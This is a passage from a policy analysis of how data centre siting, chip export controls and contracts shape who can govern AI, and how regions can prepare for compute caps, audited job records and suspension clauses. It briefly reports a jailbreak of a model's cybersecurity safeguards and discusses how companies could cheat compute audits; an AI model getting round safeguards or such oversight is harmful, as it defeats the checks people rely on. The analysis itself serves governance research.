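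Customers may also fail together. Suppose a utility has ten data centre customers, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the utility could expect to lose about one customer and might cover the loss with a small charge on the others. If all ten depend on the same AI boom, there could be almost a 10% chance of losing them all. The utility would then have no data centres left to charge, and other utilities would be looking for replacement customers at the same time.

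Longer contracts, larger collateral and faster repayment would leave households less to pay if the demand does not come. But a region that imposes these terms alone may lose the data centre campus to a neighbour with easier ones, a loss that would matter if demand surged. Common rules across a state or a whole grid would make such undercutting harder, though a developer could still go abroad or build its own gas plant.

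## How the siting and ownership of compute shape who can govern AI later

A developer that dislikes one region's terms can build in another country. The government of the country where it builds, the data centre's owner and the maker of its chips may all gain some control over how people use AI. This governance leverage is the practical ability to see, set conditions on or stop the use of compute. A region that negotiates over a power line may therefore be helping to decide who has that leverage in the 2030s.

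### Why governments try to control compute

A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy and send abroad in seconds, but the chips that run it are physical goods in large buildings. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gave an influential early account of why this makes compute a good target for regulation. Large sites are easy to detect, and governments can count chips and withhold them from particular users. The chips also depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest features.

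Detecting data centres has worked well so far. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer. They measured the cooling equipment on the roofs, left out a zone with too little cooling for AI chips, and estimated that four buildings could power 286 MW of servers. They also estimated from Huawei's chip sales that the chips already running there have about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The world's largest AI site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

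Counting chips is harder. The 90% interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000, a fourfold range, although even the top figure is about an eighth of Colossus 2. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Satellite images also reveal little about how the chips are used, because a site that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a "know your customer" scheme requiring cloud companies to identify who rents their chips.

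### How early choices become hard to change

Lock-in occurs when an early choice makes later alternatives much more costly. Sunk cost is one cause. Once the region has spent $8 billion on power plants and lines for a campus, using them costs little more, while supplying a different site could cost billions again. Contracts and laws have a similar effect. Some of Anthropic's compute commitments run until 2045, and Virginia has promised tax exemptions through 2035.

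A country that trains its engineers on one company's chips will also find it expensive to switch to another's. Most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools. Epoch AI describes the Chinese alternatives as unstable and poorly documented, and expects that for at least a few years Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them.

David Collingridge described the resulting problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. In 2027, the region can still attach almost any condition to the power supply, but it cannot know what AI will be able to do in 2037. By the time it finds out, it will depend on the campus for payments and jobs.

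The dilemma is less severe for compute than it sounds, because governments can already expect to want to know who is using a very large cluster and to be able to stop some uses of it, even if they cannot predict which. They can write these general powers into a contract or design them into a building before they know how they will use them.

A region's bargaining position also depends on timing, and is probably strongest before it signs an agreement to host a data centre. The economist Raymond Vernon observed in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that a foreign mining company has the upper hand before it invests, and the host government has it afterwards, because the company cannot move the mine. A data centre only partly fits this pattern, because chips make up about two-thirds of its cost and the owner replaces them every few years. The owner can therefore threaten to install the next set elsewhere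 while the region is still paying for its power plants.

### Will today's sites still hold the compute?

If two premises are true, a decision about where to build a data centre is partly a decision about who will be able to govern AI. The first is that the sites companies choose now will hold much of the world's compute when transformative AI arrives. The second is that whoever has jurisdiction over those sites, owns them or supplies their chips can set conditions on how people use the compute.

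Whether today's sites will matter depends mainly on how fast the industry grows. If capacity grows at a yearly rate g for t years, and existing sites expand by a factor e, their share of the total is

share = e / (1 + g)^t

The table applies this to the thirteen years from the end of 2026 to the start of 2040. The growth rates are illustrative. The 2.5-fold expansion matches the growth of Meta's plan for its Hyperion campus.

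| Yearly growth in capacity | Share in 2040 if today's sites stay the same size | Share in 2040 if they grow 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 16% | 41% |
| 30% | 3% | 8% |

Companies also like to build near existing power lines, fibre and skilled workers, so a country may keep its share of the world's compute longer than any single site does. At the end of 2026, the United States has 56 GW of data centre capacity of all kinds, according to Everlyn and colleagues. China has over 24 GW, the rest of Asia and the Pacific about 15 GW, Europe, the Middle East and Africa about 14 GW, and Latin America about 2 GW. The United States therefore has about half the total.

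Replacing the chips every few years does not change these shares much, because new chips need power and cooling and can go into the old buildings. But it makes each site depend on whoever supplies the next set. If efficiency rises 3.6-fold in five years, as it did between Nvidia's V100 and H100, a site that gets no new chips will do 28% as much computing as a rival that has them and uses the same power. The chip supplier's leverage therefore grows with each replacement, while the host country's may shrink.

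### Who can set conditions?

Several bodies can have different powers over the same data centre. Governments also have power over the companies that develop AI models, wherever those companies' chips are.

| Source of leverage | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction over the site | inspecting, taxing or closing it | the owner can move its work to another country |
| Ownership | choosing customers and refusing others | the owner's home government can overrule it |
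| Chip supply | withholding new chips | installed chips keep working |
| Law over the AI developer | withdrawing a model everywhere at once | other developers may offer similar models |

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. The order gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known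 US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, so even a country with the servers on its own soil would have lost access. This is strong evidence that hosting a data centre gives a country little control over models that a foreign company runs there.

Anthropic restored access within three weeks. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the order achieved little because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and stayed available. That is a good reason to doubt the security benefit, but the government did get Anthropic to agree to more safeguards as a condition of lifting the controls. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the intervening work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models,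 but objects that this order did not follow a clear and transparent legal process.

Other countries cannot easily tell what to expect. In October the US government had still not published its framework for testing advanced models. One unknown, according to Conner (2026) in the legal website Lawfare, is whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The November rule on chips

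The United States tightened its control over chip supply on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States are largely exempt, so an American company can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

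A week later, Nvidia told the companies that build its chips into servers to stop shipping to the first four countries. It was not publicly known whether the halt would be temporary, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), which carries a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report. The rule requires licences rather than banning sales, so Nvidia's halt was stricter than the law, at least for a time. Customers who had already arranged land and power had no say in the decision.

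The rule also covers chips that never enter China. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries, and according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to close this loophole. A supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. About 760 H100s would reach it, drawing roughly 1 MW, so a 2 GW campus could exceed the threshold by renting these companies about 0.05% of its capacity.

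The restrictions still apply if an owner changes how it uses the chips after delivery. But US officials cannot easily switch off a chip in Asia. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Much of the US government's control over installed chips therefore depends on their owners wanting new ones.

### Ways around the controls

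Better algorithms weaken any control that depends on the size of a site. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. If an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak, a run of that size needs roughly 29,000 chips for 100 days. It would draw about 40 MW and be hard to hide. If the compute needed for the same capability keeps halving every eight months, four years later 450 chips could train an equally capable model in 100 days, and they would fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre.

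Control over large sites therefore delays the spread of a given capability but cannot prevent it for long. It gives more lasting leverage over the most advanced models, because developers with the most compute can use the same efficiency gains to build even more capable ones. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that GPT-4 was trained on roughly 25,000 chips and cites expert estimates that training could take millions by 2030.

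A developer could also split a training run between countries. Google's 2023 technical report on its first Gemini models describes training the largest of them across several data centres. If a developer split a 2 GW run equally between four countries, any one of them could slow the run by closing its site but could not easily stop it. The split would do little to hide the run, because a 500 MW campus is also visible from space. The US rule counts data centres together if their owners link them to work as one. Hundreds of small sites would be harder to find, but coordinating them would be slower and more expensive.

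Smuggling clearly happens, but it probably matters more to individual Chinese companies than to the national balance. Bloomberg reported in November that Nvidia chips banned from export to China were running in at least two data centres with links to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). Cody's argument that controls work on chips because nobody can secretly move large numbers of them across borders therefore looks too confident. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a key component of AI chips, as China supplies in 2028, it would still produce only 11% of Nvidia's output. Huawei would have about as much of this memory as Nvidia, but Nvidia would get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte.

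Legal sales could have a larger effect. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

The most important objection to chip controls is that they may permanently end the supplier's leverage by giving the country that loses access more reason to make its own chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes Huawei as increasingly central to Chinese AI now that smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models are all harder to get. Sastry and colleagues report that some experts fear controls speed up China's independence from foreign chips, while others point out that China was pursuing it long before the first major controls in October 2022.

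So far the controls have preserved a large gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. The controls may still make Huawei stronger in the 2030s than it would have been without them, but nobody can test that yet.

### A Gulf campus on American terms

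The United Arab Emirates has one of the most ambitious plans to gain influence by hosting compute. In May 2025 its president and the US president unveiled the first gigawatt of a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati company G42 leads the project with American partners, under an agreement between the two governments. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that G42's chief executive hopes to turn AI services into an export industry.

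In July 2026 the United States made it easier to send Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes this as a reward for military help. According to Mattone's *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (2026), G42 may now buy the most advanced chips without limit, but it has to become an American company within nine months. Critics feared that the campus could still rent its capacity to Chinese companies, but the November rule makes that harder.

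The UAE is therefore gaining chips by giving up some control over the company that will use them. It keeps jurisdiction over the site, and in an emergency it could cut off the power. But the United States will have leverage over the campus through its owner as well as its chips, and an Emirati government that closed the site would lose the export industry it had built the site for.

Hosting also brings physical demands and risks. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the campus, at full size, could use power equal to a quarter of the country's present demand. Iran has no legal claim on the project but has already changed it. In September, officials were revising the plan because the war had made them reconsider where and how to build critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources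 say* (2026).

### What does "compute sovereignty" give a country?

Many governments without a leading AI company want "sovereign" compute. Sastry and colleagues point out that this can mean compute located in the country, or compute that a domestic organisation also owns. A country that relies on foreign data centres may face spying, sabotage, price rises or political pressure. Governments can rent compute from the big American cloud services, which is quick but strengthens the companies they depend on, or build their own facilities, which takes longer.

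A country can own a data centre and still need foreign chips, foreign software and a foreign company's models. As of 2026, a domestic owner in Malaysia or Brazil needs a US licence for new chips. China is not yet an alternative supplier, because Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad while it struggles to meet demand at home (Shilov, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026).

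The best reply is that chips already in place keep working, and anyone can download and run open-weight models, including strong Chinese ones such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. A government with its own chips could run these for its hospitals, courts and armed forces even if every foreign company withdrew its service. At Epoch AI's typical prices, 100 MW of servers would cost about $4.4 billion, including about $3 billion for chips and other hardware that would need replacing after roughly six years. Many countries could afford that as insurance. That much computing power would not let them train a leading model, and their advantage would fade within a few years if the supply of chips stopped.

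Hosting someone else's campus brings different benefits, mainly tax revenue, some jobs and a chance to set rules. How much a host can demand depends on how easily the developer could go elsewhere. The region's 2 GW campus would be less than 2% of the world's present data centre capacity, so a developer could probably avoid any unusual condition by moving. Together, all countries except the United States and China have about 28% of that capacity. If they agreed on common conditions, such as reporting very large training runs, companies would find the conditions much harder to avoid. However, American companies own many of the data centres in these countries, so the United States would have some power to oppose the conditions and might use it.

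A host has even less influence over a campus that never connects to its grid, because it cannot attach conditions to the power supply.

### If transformative AI comes in 2028 or in 2040

A campus takes more than a year to build, so nearly all the compute available in early 2028 will be at sites that already exist or are under construction. The region's campus would not open until 2031. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, companies' decisions in 2027 about where to build will therefore have almost no effect on who can govern it.

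The United States would have by far the most leverage. It has about half of the world's data centre capacity, most of the leading AI companies and the main chip designer. Cottier and Bye expect China's Horinger site to stay far behind xAI's Colossus 2 until at least 2028. China could narrow the gap by stealing models. If a US company soon trained a superhuman AI researcher, Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself. But China would still need chips to run many copies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the American advantage lies in total compute more than in the quality of models. Governments could still change the distribution of chips before 2028, because a shipment takes only months, and they could pass laws that apply to existing sites.

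| | Transformative AI in 2028 | Transformative AI in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at sites that exist or are under construction now | nearly all of it | perhaps 3–41% |
| Leading chip supplier | almost certainly Nvidia, under US law | unknown |
| The region's campus | not yet open | on its second set of chips |
| What decisions in 2027 can still affect | who receives chips, and laws for existing sites | the location of power lines, contract terms and skills |

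By 2040 the American lead in chips may have disappeared. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, and Huawei plans to use a new way of stacking circuits from 2030. If chips became plentiful everywhere, electricity would limit AI more, giving an advantage to countries that can build power plants quickly. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) presents China's huge expansion of power generation as such an advantage.

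Today's export rules are also a poor guide to the rules in 2040. The United States set up a worldwide licensing system in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It announced four months later that it would not enforce the system, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. This took less time than the region would wait for a gas turbine. A country that accepts a campus because it expects reliable access to American chips is forecasting US policy over several presidencies.

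The region's own choices would matter more in the later case. A power line and a substation that open in 2031 would still have decades of life left in 2040, and companies would probably still want to put compute near them. If the region owns them and has kept the right to renew its supply contract on new terms, it will have some leverage over whoever owns the chips by then, but if it has signed a 30-year contract with no conditions, it will have very little until 2061.

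## Keeping later limits on AI possible after the money is spent

A government can have full legal power over a data centre and still find that power too difficult politically to use, because a limit on AI would take income from everyone who has paid for the site. Opposition to limits is likely to grow as companies build more, so regions have a reason to prepare for limits before construction starts.

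### How construction turns people against limits

An owner has much more to lose once it has bought the equipment. Suppose a 1 GW data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, Epoch AI's central estimate, and would bring in $9.5 billion a year in revenue. If a cap on AI use stops the project before construction, the owner loses a profit of $1 billion a year. If the cap closes the finished site, the owner loses $8.9 billion a year, because it saves about $0.6 billion on electricity but still has to pay for the chips and buildings. The owner has about nine times as much reason to fight a cap once the site is built.

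The region's interests change in a similar way. In 2027 it can turn the campus down and lose little. In 2036, after five years of payments, it will still owe $6.9 billion for the power plants and lines, and a cap that closed the campus would take away the customer they were meant for. Lenders would lose interest payments, pension funds would lose money on shares and bonds, workers would lose their jobs, and towns would lose tax revenue. A town that has waived most of the tax has less reason to defend the campus. FAS, a science policy group, cites research from Ohio which found that tax breaks for data centres were reducing the money available for public services.

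People who would benefit from a limit are usually harder to organise than those who would lose money from it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones. If a cap cost five owners $9 billion each and was worth $1,000 to each of 100 million people, the public would gain more than twice what the owners lost. But each owner could afford a team of lobbyists, while few members of the public would spend much time or money campaigning for $1,000.

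### What happened with power plants

The electricity industry has often lobbied to protect assets that were losing value. In Ohio, two nuclear plants owned by a FirstEnergy subsidiary could not compete with cheap gas. In 2019 the state legislature passed a law that would have made electricity customers pay about $1 billion to support them. FirstEnergy later admitted paying about $60 million to an organisation controlled by the speaker of the Ohio House, who went to prison. The legislature repealed the nuclear subsidy in 2021.

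Bribery is an extreme case, but Leah Stokes describes legal lobbying with similar aims in *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020). She studied clean energy laws in four US states and found that utilities and fossil fuel companies had weakened or reversed several of them. Case studies like these show that owners resist policies that threaten them, but cannot show how much of the lobbying was due to money already spent, because companies also lobby for future profits.

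Owners of finished projects do not always overcome public opposition. The Long Island Lighting Company finished a nuclear plant at Shoreham, New York, at a cost of about $6 billion, but residents and local officials doubted that people could leave the island quickly enough after an accident. In 1989 the company agreed never to run the plant commercially and to sell it to the state for $1, but only in return for being allowed to recover most of the cost from its customers.

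Germany has also paid for closures. It shut eight reactors soon after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and set closing dates for the rest. Ten years later, it agreed to pay the reactors' owners about €2.4 billion. For its exit from coal, it promised €4.35 billion to two lignite companies and up to €40 billion to the mining regions. A government that limits AI may likewise have to spend more on compensating towns and workers than on compensating shareholders.

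Evidence from AI companies is mixed on whether financial interest leads people to oppose limits. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies the AI industry likes. But Brockman also co-wrote one of the main proposals for limits. In July, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing AI down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Many of them presumably own shares in their employers, so financial interest does not determine what people will support.

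Public hostility can also lead to badly designed limits. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, warns that a backlash could produce broad bans on new data centres. A ban would make existing sites more valuable by limiting supply, so their owners might not oppose it very hard. A region with a half-built campus would lose heavily.

### The limits that people now propose

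Most current proposals would restrict the development of more capable AI but let companies keep selling services. The AI Futures Project wants US companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and wants the government to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Companies could keep using their chips during a pause. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring them to use all their compute for inference, which would leave none for building better models.

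*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a milder version that caps the share of compute a company may spend on improving its AI. In the paper's example, this share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

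AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a longer agreement between the United States and China, called Plan A, that delays AI far beyond human ability from 2030 to 2040. The two countries would move almost all AI chips to licensed data centres, where each could send auditors. Companies could still train and sell models there, under a ceiling on capability that rises over time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement that would keep today's safe applications available but restrict large training runs and dangerous research until developers can go further safely.

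In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that companies agree among themselves to limit how capable AI may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Investors therefore have little basis for estimating what the limits would cost them.

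Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A perplexity of 10 means the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming the idea of shared measures but identifying three drawbacks of perplexity. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises these drawbacks.

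A limit based on perplexity would miss gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model on perplexity but scored only 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first. A company could also worsen its perplexity score on purpose without weakening its model. And because the limit would restrict only pretraining, it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI with the wrong goals.

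These criticisms are convincing, and there is some evidence of how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among publicly downloadable models, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models overall. If this also holds for the leading companies' models, a perplexity limit might slow progress by half at most.

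Amodei opposes a pause and suggests making companies wait 60–90 days before they use a much more capable new model to develop the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

### Limits on training and limits on all use

The table gives rough judgements of how each limit would affect the region's campus.

| Limit | What it restricts | Likely effect on the 2 GW campus |
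|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | research use of the newest models | almost none |
| Perplexity limit | pretraining beyond a threshold | more reinforcement learning, and less need for one huge linked cluster |
| Cap on research compute | the share spent on improving AI | chips keep running, probably at lower prices |
| Long halt to large training runs | new, more capable models | existing services continue, but demand grows more slowly |
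| Plan A | unlicensed sites, and models above the ceiling | valuable with a licence, without chips otherwise |
| Ban on all use | everything | no income |

Under the cap on research compute, customers in Larsen and Dean's example would get 2.7 times as much compute as before, so the price would probably fall. If customers buy 2% more for every 1% cut in price, the price falls by 39% and revenue from them rises by 64%. If they buy only 0.8% more, the price falls by 71% and revenue falls by 22%. The shortage of compute in 2026 makes a rise in revenue more likely at first. But companies would need fewer new data centres, because research takes up most of their compute now. The cap would therefore harm a campus still looking for a customer more than one that already has a contract.

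None of these proposals would ban all use of AI, though a government might order a ban in an emergency. By the formula used earlier for idle assets, a new set of chips would lose about 20% of its value in a one-year ban, or $6 billion per gigawatt, while a new gas plant would lose 8%. The ban might be short, since international agreements often fail. Astral Codex Ten points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

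Plan A carries an additional risk for investors. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country might hold "kill switches" that could destroy the other's new chips if the agreement broke down. If investors saw a 2% chance of this each year, they would want about two percentage points more return, or almost $0.9 billion a year on a $44 billion data centre.

### Records and monitoring equipment

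Every limit in the table except switching the chips off depends on knowing what the chips are doing. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a waiting period needs audited records, because a company could otherwise break the rule on chips that nobody monitors.

In the full version of Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company records every job in a database, with the chip hours, type of work, user, model and data. Auditors check the database, and the public sees only the totals. Dean and Larsen admit that companies could cheat the basic system, but think extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if a company cheats. If that means 6% of the company's compute, a company under a 15% cap might be using 21% for research.

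Auditors would also need a clear definition of research that improves AI. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) recommends including doubtful cases and ignoring work that uses very little compute. Including doubtful cases would make cheating harder, but some harmless projects would count against the cap.

A company can add record-keeping software to a working data centre fairly cheaply, although it cannot recreate records it never kept. Monitoring hardware can be expensive to add later. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the cost of verification at perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre, or $44–440 million per gigawatt at Epoch AI's typical price. If an owner had to close a 1 GW site for a month to install the hardware later, the idle time alone would cost about $0.7 billion. The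 owner could avoid most of that cost by waiting to install the hardware until the chips are replaced, but that might take six years.

The hardware for Plan A will not be ready for another one to two years, so a data centre that opens in 2027 can only leave room for it. The region's campus opens in 2031 and could have it from the start.

### Halls that inspectors can tell apart

Inspectors could check a limit on training more easily if training and inference took place in separate halls. A large training run needs fast connections between thousands of chips, while inference usually needs them only within small groups. A developer could therefore give the inference halls slow connections to everything else and let inspectors check the cables and switches. Separate electricity meters would give another clue, because inference demand follows customers' daily habits, while a large training run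 draws power around the clock.

Kaplan's reply helps to explain a weakness in this approach. In reinforcement learning, a company runs many copies of a model on practice tasks, which looks much like inference and does not need fast connections across the whole site. If companies relied more on reinforcement learning, an "inference" hall could do much of the work of building a better model, so inspectors would still need the records.

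Separate halls also reduce flexibility. The developer can limit this loss by planning separate network rooms and meters now but leaving the halls connected until a government imposes a limit. Disconnecting them would take little work, whereas in a building with one shared network, the developer might have to rewire whole halls while the chips sat idle.

### Who pays if a government suspends use

A suspension clause is the cheapest of these measures to include at the start. Suppose the region and the developer both see a 10% chance that a government will stop all use of the campus for two years. The region would still owe about $770 million a year, or $1.54 billion in total. If the developer promises in 2027 to keep paying this amount, the expected cost of the promise is $154 million, and the region could offer a discount of that size in return. Once the government announces the suspension,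 the same promise costs the full $1.54 billion, and the developer has no reason to make it.

The clause should also define what counts as a suspension. If the campus may still serve customers, a limit on training should not release the developer from its payments. Otherwise a developer with too little business could use a mild limit as an excuse to leave the contract.

Governments need to decide in advance whether they will compensate developers for later limits, and two European cases suggest that early warnings matter. Germany extended the lives of its nuclear plants in 2010 and reversed the decision a few months later. Its constitutional court ruled in 2016 that the owners deserved compensation, partly for money they had invested because of the extension. When the Netherlands banned coal power from 2030, two companies with new coal plants demanded compensation. A Dutch court rejected their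 claims in 2022, partly because the companies could have foreseen such measures when they built the plants. Courts elsewhere may decide differently, but a government that warns developers before they build will probably owe them less.

Guaranteeing investors full compensation would make them less hostile to limits, but it would also make limits much more expensive for taxpayers and encourage companies to build sites that a government may have to close. A better compromise might be to help workers and towns but leave the developer to insure itself or accept the risk.

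### Power plants with other customers

If the region's power plants can serve other customers, the region will lose less from a limit and have less reason to oppose one. If those customers would pay 60% of the fixed costs, the region's yearly loss during a suspension would fall from $770 million to about $310 million. The owner of an off-grid plant would have to pay for a grid connection whether it builds one now or later, but a connection ordered after a suspension begins might be finished too late to help.

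### Objections to preparing for limits

Records of every computing job could help a government spy on people or control who may use AI. Dean and Larsen's sample database has a column for users, so a careless design could reveal who was using AI and for what. Auditors could reduce this danger by keeping the detailed records inside the company and publishing only totals. Caps on research may also spread power in one respect, because giving outsiders access to AI stops companies from keeping its benefits to themselves, as Westover and Sheffield note.

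A power to block models is harder to make safe. Amodei wants the US government to have it, subject to a clear legal process that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland thinks the power would unavoidably involve disputed judgements but would still be better than trusting companies to weigh the risks to the public. This view is reasonable, though the sudden order against Anthropic's models in June shows why the legal process matters. Kill switches are riskier still, because a rival or hacker might use them during a crisis.

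Preparation may also lock in a poor rule. A region that had designed its campus around a perplexity limit would already have to reconsider after Kaplan's reply. It is safer to build in things that many rules would need, such as meters, records and separate network rooms, and to leave the thresholds to later law. Even then, owners of licensed sites may resist attempts to relax a system that keeps competitors out. By contrast, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues for early work because politicians will adopt a flawed method later if nobody develops workable ones now.

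Federal law could override the region's conditions. Amodei wants any federal law on AI safety to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Congress instead barred states from making their own rules, some of the region's conditions might become unenforceable, but the region's agreement about who pays for the power plants would probably still hold.

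Preparation in one region may achieve little if its rivals do nothing. FAS warns that data centre owners may move to states with weaker rules, and OpenAI argues that without shared rules, careful companies will fall behind. Lifland makes a similar point about countries. He thinks making AI safe will take many years, much longer than the US lead over China.

This objection is strong against costly limits that one region or company adopts alone, but weaker against cheap preparation, which can pay for itself. Suppose monitoring hardware costs $440 million per gigawatt, the top of the range, and a site without it would have to close for a year if an agreement like Plan A took effect. The closure would cost about $7.9 billion, so the hardware is worth buying if the chance of such an agreement is above roughly 6%. With hardware at the bottom of the cost range, the threshold is about 0.6%. A developer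 who thinks an agreement is less likely than that could still leave space for the hardware and sign the suspension clause, since neither would give its rivals much of an advantage.
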